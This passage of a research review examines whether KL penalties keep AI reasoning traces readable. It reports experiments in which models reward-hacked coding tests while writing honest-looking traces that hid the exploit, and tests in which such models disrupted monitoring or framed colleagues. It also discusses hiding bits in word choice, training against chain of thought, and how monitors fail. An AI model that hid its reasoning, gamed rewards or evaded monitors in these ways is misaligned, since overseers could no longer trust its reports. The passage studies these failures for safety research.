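A policy with zero KL divergence from its reference is exactly as legible as the reference and has the same faults. If 5 percent of the reference's traces are unfaithful, so are 5 percent of the policy's. The policy also earns the same reward, so a policy that has learned to score higher must have diverged from the reference. A better reference gives training a more readable starting point and can change how much each kind of departure adds to the KL divergence.

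### Four kinds of reference

A pretrained model has been trained only to predict text, so its reasoning traces can't contain an encoding that outcome-based training produced, unless its training text included output from models trained that way. But it is often bad at hard problems, so it gives right answers a low probability and the penalty on them is large. Its training text also includes shorthand, program code and ciphers, so it may give odd text a higher probability than a model tuned to write explanations would.

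The usual reference is a model after supervised fine-tuning. If people wrote the reasoning in the fine-tuning examples, they wrote it for other people to follow. Fine-tuning can also narrow the style, so that some codes increase the KL divergence more. Suppose a pretrained model uses two phrasings equally often, and fine-tuning raises one of them to 99.9 percent. Encoding a balanced bit in that choice then adds an average of 3.5 nats to the divergence instead of 0.69. The policy would have to spread the bit over nearly 700 such choices to get back to 0.69. However, a harmless switch to the rare phrasing now adds 6.9 nats.

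A narrow reference can also be confidently wrong. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), Rudner, Lu and colleagues trained simulated robots with a penalty towards a network fitted to expert demonstrations. The network's predictions became more certain in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, when they should have become less certain, and the penalty then pulled the policy towards poor predictions. The result doesn't transfer directly to language models, because robot movements are continuous and tokens are discrete. Still, a reference tuned on a few thousand easy solutions might be similarly overconfident on hard problems.

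A model fine-tuned on another reasoning model's traces is likely to be better at the task, so right answers add less divergence, but it also learns any flaws in those traces. An earlier checkpoint of the same reinforcement learning run is even closer to the final policy, but it has already been through some of the training the penalty was meant to restrain.

### What happens when the reference keeps moving

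Long training runs, like R1-Zero's, often replace the reference as they go. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes prolonged training on reasoning tasks, reports that the KL term can dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates. It therefore periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models to reason more briefly, also refreshes its reference, so that the reference follows the policy's progress without allowing one large drift.

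Many small drifts can still add up, as they did over the three 1-nat stages in the last section. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, the policy after t stages is

policy(y) = original reference(y) · exp(t · r(y)/β) / Z

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) states the same result in terms of the coefficient. The optimum after t stages is the same as that of a single run penalised against the original reference with β divided by t. Ten stages with a β of 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as one run with a β of 0.01, where a reward gain of 1 could offset the penalty on 144 balanced hidden bits instead of 14. R1-Zero's run had 26 stages with a coefficient of 0.001, which would correspond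 to a single run with a coefficient of about 0.00004 if each stage had reached its optimum.

Suppose the original reference model writes a coded trace once in a million responses. Suppose also that coded traces lead to the right answer 90 percent of the time and plain ones 80 percent, and that β is 0.1. Each stage then multiplies the odds of a coded trace by e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. The divergences in the table count only the choice between coded and plain traces.

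| After stage | Share of coded traces | KL from the stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 55% | 0.12 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.001 | 13.8 |

The divergences of all twenty stages add up to only 0.5 nats, but the final policy's divergence from the original model is 13.8 nats. With a fixed reference and the same β, coded traces would have stayed below three in a million. A developer who resets the reference can detect this kind of drift by keeping the original model and also measuring the divergence from it, which requires running one more model.

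The example assumes that training finds the optimum at every stage. At the start, a real trainer would need about a million samples to find one coded trace, so it would have little to reinforce until something else made them more common. If the original reference wrote coded traces once in a thousand responses, they would be easier to find and would make up half of all responses after seven stages.

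Developers still have good reasons to reset the reference. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, a policy can approach the highest reward only if the penalty toward a fixed reference is weak, while resets allow a strong penalty at each stage because small improvements accumulate. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts and compared the results with reference summaries. A one-billion-parameter model won 78 percent of these comparisons with resets and 62 percent with a fixed reference. Lowering β under a fixed reference did not match the result with resets, so the two methods differ in practice even where their theoretical optimum is the same, though neither paper measured legibility.

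### Traces inherited from earlier models

A new model's reference often comes from an older model's output, so a fault in one generation can reach the next. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises this concern about Anthropic's Claude models ("CoT" means chain of thought). According to the post, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's traces to the reward function, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Another error had earlier exposed under 0.01 percent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's traces had also been open to oversight during training, apparently because Anthropic's priorities on the question were unclear. A comment under the post quotes a passage, apparently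 from Anthropic, according to which one of the errors affected only office tasks, tasks using a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments.

A reward that depends on the trace can discourage a model from openly stating things that lower its score. Redwood Research warns in a post that if developers use such a model's traces to start off the reasoning of later models, "the future models could partially inherit obfuscated thinking". The post gives no evidence that this has happened.

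Imitation could pass on a code more easily than reinforcement learning could discover it. Suppose an older model encodes a hidden value in a choice between two phrasings. A student trained to imitate that model can predict each choice with certainty, instead of guessing, if it can work out the value. This lowers its training loss by 0.69 nats per choice, so the loss falls with each bit the student learns, while an outcome reward may not rise until the whole code works. The student must also learn to use the code, and the older model's answers teach that too. This argument follows from the form of the loss, and an experiment would have to show how often students learn codes this way.

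If the resulting model then becomes the reference, the penalty works against a return to plain reasoning. Suppose the reference writes coded traces 90 percent of the time. A model that always writes coded traces then has a divergence of 0.11 nats from it, and one that always writes plain traces has a divergence of 2.3. At a β of 0.02, the difference reduces the reward by only 0.04, so a developer who knew about the code could easily train it away. A developer who didn't know would see a low divergence and have no reason to try.

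The incidents may have had a milder effect than teaching models a code. One guess, in an appendix to the post, is that training against traces mostly makes a model less inclined to write down reasoning it can do without, and does little to help it reason in a disguised form. According to the appendix, Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but the accidents probably weren't the main reason. It suggests that some of the data used to start off their reasoning may show models solving problems without writing out the thinking. A later model trained on such data would learn to omit reasoning rather than hide it in the text.

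### Why nobody can simply pick out the clean traces

Filtering the traces before fine-tuning the reference on them is circular for the same reason Anwar and colleagues give in their argument about detecting steganography. To build a distribution of benign traces, a developer must first identify the steganographic ones, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

A filter can still remove open gibberish. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 traces are garbled and 100 others contain a hidden code in normal prose. If a judge removes only the garbled traces, 9,000 remain, and the share with hidden code rises from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. A KL penalty towards a model trained on the remaining traces would discourage garbled text but not the hidden code.

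Anwar and colleagues add that normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods, so a reference taken from one model may not suit another. They cite an odd passage from OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. Comparing o3 with a different model would show only that the passage is unusual. They propose comparing how much a trace helps different readers, which doesn't require a reference distribution.

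The circularity is weaker when a developer can trust a trace because of where it came from. A solution that a person wrote before language models existed can't contain a code that a language model invented, and no one has to inspect it to know this. So the penalty is most likely to work with a reference model trained on human reasoning of known origin. But that model only approximates human writing, so it will assign some probability to text that people would never write.

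### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Cohen and colleagues study this gap in the same paper as the Mixtral experiment, where a policy used up its KL budget to stay silent. They ask whether a KL penalty towards a model of trusted people keeps an agent from doing things those people would never do. They consider behaviour in general and don't discuss reasoning traces.

The paper's argument starts from the fact that KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A policy can therefore be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the trusted person, while the policy is far from the person. The paper proves this with coin flips. Suppose the person never takes some action, while the imitator takes it 5 percent of the time. Imitation training aims for a small KL(person ‖ imitator), which here is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. If the policy copies the imitator exactly, KL(policy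 ‖ imitator) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the people it imitates. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and the imitator predicts with a weighted average of the programs that fit its data. No real computer could run this method, called Solomonoff induction, but it represents an extremely careful and open-minded learner.

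The proof takes a program that describes the people and adds a clause that switches to a policy earning nearly the highest possible reward once a certain event happens. Until the event happens, the original and altered programs make the same predictions, so they fit the data equally well. The clause makes the program Δ bits longer. These bits specify the event, the reward and how close to the maximum the policy should come, and include a fixed amount of code for finding such a policy. Since the same clause can be added to every program, the altered programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight when the event first occurs. The imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that much probability, so a policy that switches to it diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

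This limit has no term for how the actual people behave or how much data there is about them. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so Δ grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also imitate people until such an event occurs and keep its whole budget for afterwards.

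Whether the limit is small depends on how long the model acts. If the clause took 500 bits, for example, the limit would be 347 nats. That is large for one 2,000-token response but very small for an agent that acts for years, which is the case the theorem covers.

Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation distance, a common alternative to KL divergence, would be worse. Under a total variation constraint, an optimal policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is the trusted person. If the KL divergence is finite, the policy at least can't do anything the reference would never do.

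### What the Mixtral experiment adds

The silent teacher example shows part of this in a real model. A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student who had just written, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict. This is a judgment about real conversations, since nobody can calculate the policy's divergence from those people.

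The trained policies also became simpler. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the reference's teacher more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat policies in 96 percent of comparisons, and more so than the 10-nat policies in 71 percent. The experiment used three runs at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that earned much less reward.

The experiment leaves one step of the theory untested. The theorem relies on near-optimal behaviour having a short description because it is near-optimal, as in "do whatever earns the most reward". Silence has a short description whether or not it earns much reward, and it happened to score well in this task. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that current models and training are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

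### An imitator that asks for help

One proposed solution is a more cautious imitator. It keeps the hypotheses about the trusted person that are probable enough given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to "yes" as the next word and 0.1 to "no", and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The cautious imitator then assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person for help instead of choosing a word.

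If the hypotheses the imitator keeps include the true description of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. This resolves the problem in the coin-flip example, because the imitator would give the forbidden action zero probability.

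The ideal version is impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would rely on where a catastrophe is possible. The method also needs people available to help when the model asks. The chance that it asks falls towards zero over time, but that chance would have to be tiny at each token for the model to finish most long reasoning traces without interruption. If the model asked at 0.1 percent of tokens, it would finish a 2,000-token trace without interruption only 14 percent of the time.

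The approach may also block the tasks people most want capable models to do. In a forum discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. David Johnston replied that where a developer can extrapolate from past rewards, they can probably extrapolate from past normal behaviour as well. The answer was that rewards may extend further than normal behaviour, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the intermediate steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves. This restriction could also rule out readable work, such as the rare proof in the earlier example.

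### How far this applies to reasoning traces

A reference model trained to imitate people can still produce text that people never write. Suppose people never write garbled derivations and the reference does so 1 percent of the time. This adds only about 0.01 nats to KL(people ‖ reference), so ordinary fine-tuning does little to correct it. But a policy allowed a KL of about 4.6 nats from the reference can write garbled derivations every time.

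The argument about new situations partly applies here. Reinforcement learning is most useful on problems harder than those in the human solutions, and on these the reference model has to guess how a person would continue. A careful predictor should spread its probability widely, which lowers the KL penalty for strange continuations. Rudner and colleagues found the opposite problem in their robot controllers, which became too certain. A real language model might be too certain or too uncertain on hard problems, so its developer would have to measure how much probability it gives to unreadable traces on them.

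The theorem is even less informative about whether a policy would benefit from unreadable reasoning. In the Mixtral task, silence itself earned reward, but a repeated symbol in a mathematics trace earns nothing unless it helps the network reach the answer. The theorem also covers any behaviour that a program can describe, while a real network has to learn both to write a code and to use it. Departures from human writing that incur only a small KL penalty may therefore not be useful, and most of them would be illegible, which a reader can notice.

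The theorem isn't needed for a code hidden in ordinary phrasing. Even if the reference wrote exactly as careful people do, a balanced bit would add only 0.69 nats to the KL divergence wherever those people use two phrasings equally often. The cautious imitator wouldn't prevent this either, because people do write both phrasings.

Johnston suggested checking the divergence at several scales, so that a high-level summary of the text would have to look as normal as the individual tokens. An answer to the forum question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* expresses a similar worry, that the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly constrains longer plans. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between the full texts, so the check would help mainly by giving extra weight to changes in content. It might expose a policy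 that had begun to argue for different conclusions, but a summary that leaves out phrasing would also leave out any message encoded in the phrasing.

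## What happened to reasoning in runs trained with a KL penalty?

In the most direct experiments on this question, the UK AI Security Institute found that models trained with a KL penalty were more likely to write what looked like an honest attempt at a problem and then cheat in the answer.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom came across the effect while using open models to reproduce Anthropic's work on reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic had found that models that learn to do this in training can go on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

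### Coding problems with a way to cheat

The models worked on programming problems so hard that they solved fewer than 2 percent of them honestly. The test system had three known flaws, and a program could pass by exploiting any one of them. One exploit ended the program with a success code before the tests could check its output. The system prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them. Passing the tests earned 4 points and putting the reasoning between the right tags earned 1, so the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

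The researchers trained with DAPO but added back the KL penalty that DAPO leaves out. A language model then compared each trace with the code that followed. It counted a trace as unfaithful if the code used an exploit that was never considered in the trace, or didn't use an exploit that was planned there.

In March, Golechha and colleagues compared training without a KL penalty (β = 0) and with one (β = 0.02) in two sizes of the open model Olmo 3, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In both sizes, the run with the penalty had more unfaithful traces, but they did not claim an effect from only two comparisons. Their account of the smaller model is also inconsistent. The text calls the run with the penalty "better", but the caption reports substantially more unfaithfulness for it. "Better" may refer to how often each run wrote gibberish, which they plotted but did not discuss. Their later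 experiments agree with the caption.

### The follow-up with more seeds

In June, UK AISI repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo with three random seeds, changing only the penalty. The models learned to hack with or without the penalty, but their reasoning traces were consistently less faithful with it. In a single pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70 percent of traces were unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100 percent with it.

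The Qwen result means the penalty can't be the only cause. The researchers suspect that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions had already made it tend to write as if it were solving the problem honestly. In March, another version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo had also hacked without mentioning it, apparently with no KL penalty (β = 0). The researchers had first trained that version on invented documents describing the exploits. They judged its traces only by searching for hacking-related words, a cruder test than having a language model read them.

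OpenAI's GPT-OSS models learned to write two traces in a row and to describe the exploit in only one of them, so a reader who saw only the other trace would have missed it. UK AISI attributes this to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already done on these models.

The penalty made it somewhat harder for models to learn to hack. In March the researchers tried values of β from 0 to 0.1 on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, and it learned to hack faster and more consistently at the lower values. However, most models still learned to hack at a β of 0.02.

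### Why would the penalty make traces less faithful?

UK AISI's proposed mechanism depends on whether the model has to write about the exploit to use it. As long as it does, traces that describe the exploit pass the tests more often, so the reward makes them more common. Once the model can produce the exploit after any trace, the content of the trace stops affecting the reward. The KL penalty still applies to the trace and pulls it back towards what the reference model would have written, an honest attempt at the problem.

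The researchers also considered whether the model had memorised the three exploits or was working them out in its internal computation. Either would explain how it can hack without writing about it. But Olmo learned the same exploits without the penalty and described them in its traces, so neither explains why the penalty made a difference. Memorisation may still be necessary for the effect, because the penalty can remove the description only if the model can still hack without writing it.

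An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty can favour the misleading trace. Suppose the reference model is asked not to cheat, and it plans an exploit in one trace out of 10,000. It uses the exploit nine times out of ten after such a trace, and once in a thousand after a trace that describes an honest attempt. The table gives the divergence from the reference, in nats, of two policies that always use the exploit.

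| What the policy always writes | Trace | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to use the exploit, then the exploit | 9.2 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| An honest-looking attempt, then the exploit | 0.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Both policies earn the same reward, but the misleading one diverges less from the reference model. The best policy keeps the reference's odds between the two kinds of response, so about 92 percent of its exploits would follow an honest-looking attempt, with only the answer changed, as in the restaurant bill example.

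That share doesn't depend on β, which may help explain why a penalty that made up only 2 to 3 percent of the loss had such a visible effect. When two kinds of trace earn the same reward, even a weak penalty can determine which kind the model learns. UK AISI also cites work by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a KL term contributing 1 percent of the loss was enough to bias a model and limit its exploration.

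The share depends on the reference. If the reference planned an exploit in 1 in 100 traces, the total divergence would be 4.7 nats for the faithful policy and still 6.9 for the misleading one. About 90 percent of the best policy's exploits would then follow a trace that described them.

However, UK AISI put its penalty in the loss, which makes the pressure towards honest-looking traces stronger than these totals suggest. As explained in the section on KL budgets, a penalty in the loss doesn't count later divergence against the earlier tokens that led to it. Making the exploit in the code less surprising therefore doesn't reduce the penalty on the trace. Only the first column of the table affects the trace, and in that column the honest-looking attempt is better by 9.2 nats. If this is right, subtracting the same penalty from the reward might produce fewer unfaithful traces, but UK AISI did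 not compare the two.

The measured divergences fit the proposed mechanism. Divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful traces than in a run where the researchers rewarded faithfulness. A developer who took low divergence as a sign of trustworthy reasoning would have preferred the run whose traces hid the cheating.

### Misleading text without a hidden code

These traces were unfaithful, but there is no evidence that they were encoded. The same three exploits worked on every problem, so the model had nothing to calculate. Recording which exploit it was about to use would have taken at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, of information, and the model had little reason to record it because any of the three would work. The researchers did not test the traces for hidden content, for example by swapping them between problems, but the reward gave the model no reason to hide any.

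The experiments support one part of the argument about KL penalties, that text close to the reference model's can mislead a reader. They don't show a model hiding reasoning it needs, because the model could leave all mention of the exploit out of its trace and get the same result.

UK AISI expects a different outcome when the model can find an exploit only by reasoning about it in writing, because the reward would then force the trace to describe the exploit regardless of the KL penalty. The researchers did not test this case, but they cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models had more trouble evading a monitor once the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Other experiments, including some that train hidden reasoning on purpose, address whether a model would learn a code under those conditions.

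### Two attempts to restore faithfulness

UK AISI tried applying the KL penalty only to the code and not to the reasoning trace. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful traces, to about 50 percent. According to one sentence in the post, the penalty applied only to the reasoning, but according to the heading, figure caption and summary, it applied only to the output. The proposed mechanism also fits only the output version, because it predicts more faithful traces when the penalty doesn't pull the reasoning back towards the reference model.

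The mechanism doesn't explain the other half, which may occur because the same weights produce both the trace and the code, so pressure on one can change the other. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates a related effect with monitors that see only a model's output. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may learn to make its reasoning look safe as well. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both. The paper's abstract discusses monitors, not KL penalties, so applying it to UK AISI's result is conjecture.

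The second attempt kept the KL penalty and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the monitor judged a trace unfaithful. Successful hacking still earned a reward of 4. Faithfulness rose to about 100 percent. The model kept hacking, but it now described what it was doing. A deduction one-eighth the size of the reward for hacking was therefore enough to overcome the effect of the KL penalty.

The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers used the same language model to score faithfulness in training and to measure it afterwards. A policy could learn to write whatever that model scores as faithful. UK AISI raises this possibility itself and is unsure how much it matters. In this experiment, a policy could easily get a high score honestly by mentioning one of three known exploits. More complicated cheating might be harder for a policy to describe and for the scoring model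 to check.

UK AISI concludes that a KL penalty on the trace is a way of training it. It uses a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who divide the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning. They predict problems when reasoning that would score well on the reasoning part can't describe the computation needed to score well on the output part. The KL penalty acts as a hidden reward on the reasoning. UK AISI therefore argues that a developer who claims not to optimise the chain of thought should disclose any such term. Its other examples are on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's token probabilities on the model's own output, and bonuses for keeping token choices varied.

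### The models that admitted to hacking behaved worse elsewhere

Models that hacked with faithful traces showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated tests about three times as often as models that hacked with unfaithful traces. The tests included chances to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The higher rate appeared both in models trained without the KL penalty and in models trained with the penalty plus the faithfulness reward, so the penalty alone can't explain the lower rate among unfaithful models.

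UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating may internalise the behaviour more deeply, while one that hacks without mentioning it may only have memorised a trick. If so, developers face a trade-off, because the models that are easiest to monitor would also generalise most harmfully from the same reward hacks.

Golechha and colleagues gave another possible explanation as a limitation of their March work. A model that has stopped writing about its aims may be just as misaligned but harder to catch. Their strict judge for those tests flagged only clear signs of bad intent, such as deliberate harm or seeking power, and a model that doesn't write about its aims gives such a judge less evidence. The March results for the smaller Olmo also don't show the threefold difference. Its average misalignment score was 4.0 percent with β at 0 and 4.3 percent with β at 0.02.

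### How far the result might extend

The researchers call the June work preliminary. The largest models used to test the penalty had 32 billion parameters, Qwen was run with one seed, and the environments had only three exploits, which were easy and worked everywhere. A model can memorise three exploits much more easily than it could learn to exploit a varied set of flaws. UK AISI adds that the most capable models may reason more faithfully to begin with, or that developers may train them to.

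Some of these conditions occur outside the experiment. The same three exploits had existed in Anthropic's real training environments. UK AISI also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several collections of tasks with known exploits, and found that the models could almost always come up with the exploit without writing any reasoning. Many exploits might therefore not need a written plan, although UK AISI notes that safety training usually stops these models from using the exploits they find.

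### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In an earlier case, R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, which was visibly hard to read. DeepSeek meant to leave the content of the reasoning unconstrained, but by UK AISI's argument, the weak KL penalty described in *DeepSeek-R1* still constrained it.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek explains why it updated the reference model during training. The policy can move far from its starting model over thousands of steps, and updating the reference was meant to balance freedom to explore against stable training. DeepSeek does not give readability as a reason for the penalty. It also suggests that the language mixing occurred because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text.

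If that is the cause, the original reference may have given some probability to switching languages. Suppose it would switch to Chinese at a given point in the text once in a thousand times. A policy that always switched there would diverge from the reference by an additional 6.9 nats. With the penalty summed over the response and R1-Zero's coefficient of 0.001, that would lower the reward by only 0.007, and by almost nothing once the reference was next replaced.

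R1-Zero therefore shows that a model trained with a weak KL penalty towards a moving reference can still produce reasoning that is hard to read. The traces might have been even less readable without the penalty, but DeepSeek published no matching run without one, so we can't tell whether it helped. Language mixing is also a mild form of illegibility, since a person who reads both languages may follow the argument easily, and it isn't evidence that the reasoning is encoded.

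DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, with the same KL coefficient and the same schedule for replacing the reference model in the first stage of reinforcement learning. To keep the language consistent, DeepSeek added its language reward and started from readable examples rather than relying on the KL penalty. Clipping would have done little to keep the policy from drifting during that stage, because DeepSeek set the limit so that a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping took effect.

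The team tested the language reward on a smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that it had trained on R1's output. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was comparable with the reward, and scores on a coding test fell slightly. A direct reward thus kept the language consistent, which R1-Zero's KL penalty had not done. But the reward covers only the choice of language, and a trace could be entirely in English and still make no sense.

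Starting from readable examples reduced accuracy more at first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the *Nature* article itself that R1-Zero solved 77.9 percent of problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while the first intermediate version of R1 solved 59.0 percent. They attribute the drop to the small number of readable examples. Further training raised R1's score to 74.0 percent in the second version and 79.8 percent in the finished model.

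### Comparisons in the penalty's favour

Other researchers have compared runs with and without a KL penalty and found that it helped, but they measured training stability and accuracy. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to turn questions into database queries, compared no penalty with one that started at a β of 0.005, fell to 0.001 after 40 steps and was removed after 80. With the penalty, a small Gemma model reached about 2 percent higher accuracy and kept its choice of tokens varied for about twice as long. Without it, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled.

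*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a harder case for training stability, in which the reward came from a model's own certainty instead of a check of its answers. A model can earn this reward by becoming confident about everything. A KL penalty with a β of 0.005 slowed this rise in confidence under all four versions of the reward in a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and it moderately reduced training collapse in a smaller model.

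These results are good reasons to use a penalty, but entropy is a poor proxy for legibility. Entropy can be high because the model spreads probability over several clear phrasings or over random characters. Keeping entropy high also preserves the choices of wording where encoding a hidden bit would add the least divergence. Neither paper looked for hidden content.

The closest controlled evidence that a KL penalty keeps language understandable still comes from Lazaridou and colleagues' 2020 picture game, in which people understood the speaker somewhat better with the penalty than without it. There seems to be no published comparison like this for a reasoning model, in which people or an independent model try to follow traces from runs that differ only in the KL penalty.

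## How likely is a model to learn encoded reasoning in practice?

Even though a KL penalty cannot rule out encoded reasoning, it would be defensible if training almost never found an encoding, and there are good reasons to expect that. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs the policy already produces occasionally. An encoding is also useless until the model can both write and read it, and plain reasoning usually works without one.

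### What training has to stumble on

Training starts from the reference model, which learned mostly from human writing. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* argues that fine-tuning therefore begins with a strong bias towards human-like text. Useful encoded traces may be so rare that training never samples them, while plain solutions appear often if the reference model can already do the task.

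Encoded reasoning is harder for training to find because the model must both write and read the same code. Suppose a model has to carry a yes-or-no value from its trace to its answer through its choice between two phrasings, one for each value. It chooses the right phrasing with probability ½ + w and gives the answer that matches the phrasing with probability ½ + r, so its answer is right with probability ½ + 2wr. Choosing the right phrasing doesn't improve accuracy if the model ignores the phrasing when it answers (r = 0), and neither does paying attention to the phrasing if the model chose it at random (w = 0). With w and r both at 0.01, accuracy is 50.02 percent, an improvement over chance that training could hardly detect amid sampling noise.

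Longer calculations are much harder to learn. Suppose the model must update a hidden yes-or-no total nine times and then give the answer, which makes ten steps, each depending on the one before. If it takes each step correctly with probability s, the answer is right with probability ½ + ½(2s − 1)¹⁰. The table shows how much reward the model gains over guessing and how much a KL penalty, summed over the response, would subtract. The figures assume that the reference makes all ten choices at random, that the model can't work out the answer internally, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. The calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from a paper.

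| Reliability of each step | Gain in reward | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.001 | Penalty at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.00000005 | 0.20 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 75% | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 0.0013 | 0.026 |
| 80% | 0.003 | 1.9 | 0.0019 | 0.039 |
| 90% | 0.054 | 3.7 | 0.0037 | 0.074 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 4.9 | 0.0049 | 0.099 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 6.9 | 0.0069 | 0.14 |

A fully learned code scores higher than no code at either value of β, but a partly learned code scores lower until each step is nearly 80 percent reliable at a β of 0.001, or about 92 percent reliable at 0.02. So a penalty far too weak to outweigh the benefit of the fully learned code can still stop the policy from learning it. This is a better argument for the KL penalty than any based on how heavily it penalizes the fully learned code.

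Most of the difficulty of learning a code would remain without the KL penalty, because a gain of 0.00000005 would still give training almost nothing to follow. A model does not face this difficulty if something rewards the steps one at a time, or if it can already follow a code from a description or has learned one by imitation.

### Hiding a message is easier than thinking in one

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (September 2026), Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel measured how hard it is for a model to learn such a code. They gave each model an ordinary question to answer and a small calculation to do at the same time, such as keeping a running total. The model had to record each intermediate result in the surface form of its answer, using a code that didn't change the text's meaning. A second model, GPT-5-mini, scored how suspicious the answer looked.

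For comparison, the researchers also tested two simpler skills. In hidden messaging, the prompt supplied the values, so the model only had to conceal them. In openly illegible reasoning, the model did the calculation in a visible code, with no other text to write. They switched off the models' usual reasoning and studied codes in the answer itself, so that a model's poor control over its reasoning trace wouldn't affect the result.

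The experiments used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. In one set of runs the prompt described a code, and in another the model designed its own. The table gives the share of hidden values that a decoder recovered from the text. Guessing would recover half.

| Behaviour | Code described in the prompt | Code designed by the model |
|---|---|---|
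| Openly illegible reasoning | near 100%, almost at once | 98% within 100 steps |
| Hidden messaging | near 100% after about 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps |
| Steganographic reasoning | 69% at step 760 | 54 to 59% from step 100 to step 280 |

None of these runs had a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain why steganographic reasoning failed. The need to look innocent can't explain it either, because the messaging runs faced the same reward deduction for suspicious text. With the described code, the model encoded the first value correctly but was near chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think it worked out the first values internally and only wrote them down, which is messaging rather than reasoning.

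Prompting alone gave the same pattern. Eight models, six of them among the highest-ranked available in July 2026, received a description of a code and worked examples. Several could hide a message accurately without looking suspicious, but essentially none could hide a calculation that way. Giving more examples to GPT-5.5, the strongest model, improved its openly illegible reasoning but not its steganographic reasoning.

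Zolkowski and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a tracking task when asked to hide its reasoning in its text. Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability and found a gain in two of them. Much of the gain arose because the instructions for encoding the reasoning also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt did. After Schulz and colleagues corrected for this, both models still showed a smaller gain, but the code in the models' text matched the hidden values no better than chance, so the code didn't produce the gain.

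### Showing the model how

A model that fails to learn encoded reasoning under reinforcement learning may be unable to reason in a hidden code, or it may just never find one. To separate these explanations, Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models, with 30 to 975 billion parameters, on finished examples with the code correctly applied, so the models didn't have to find a code themselves.

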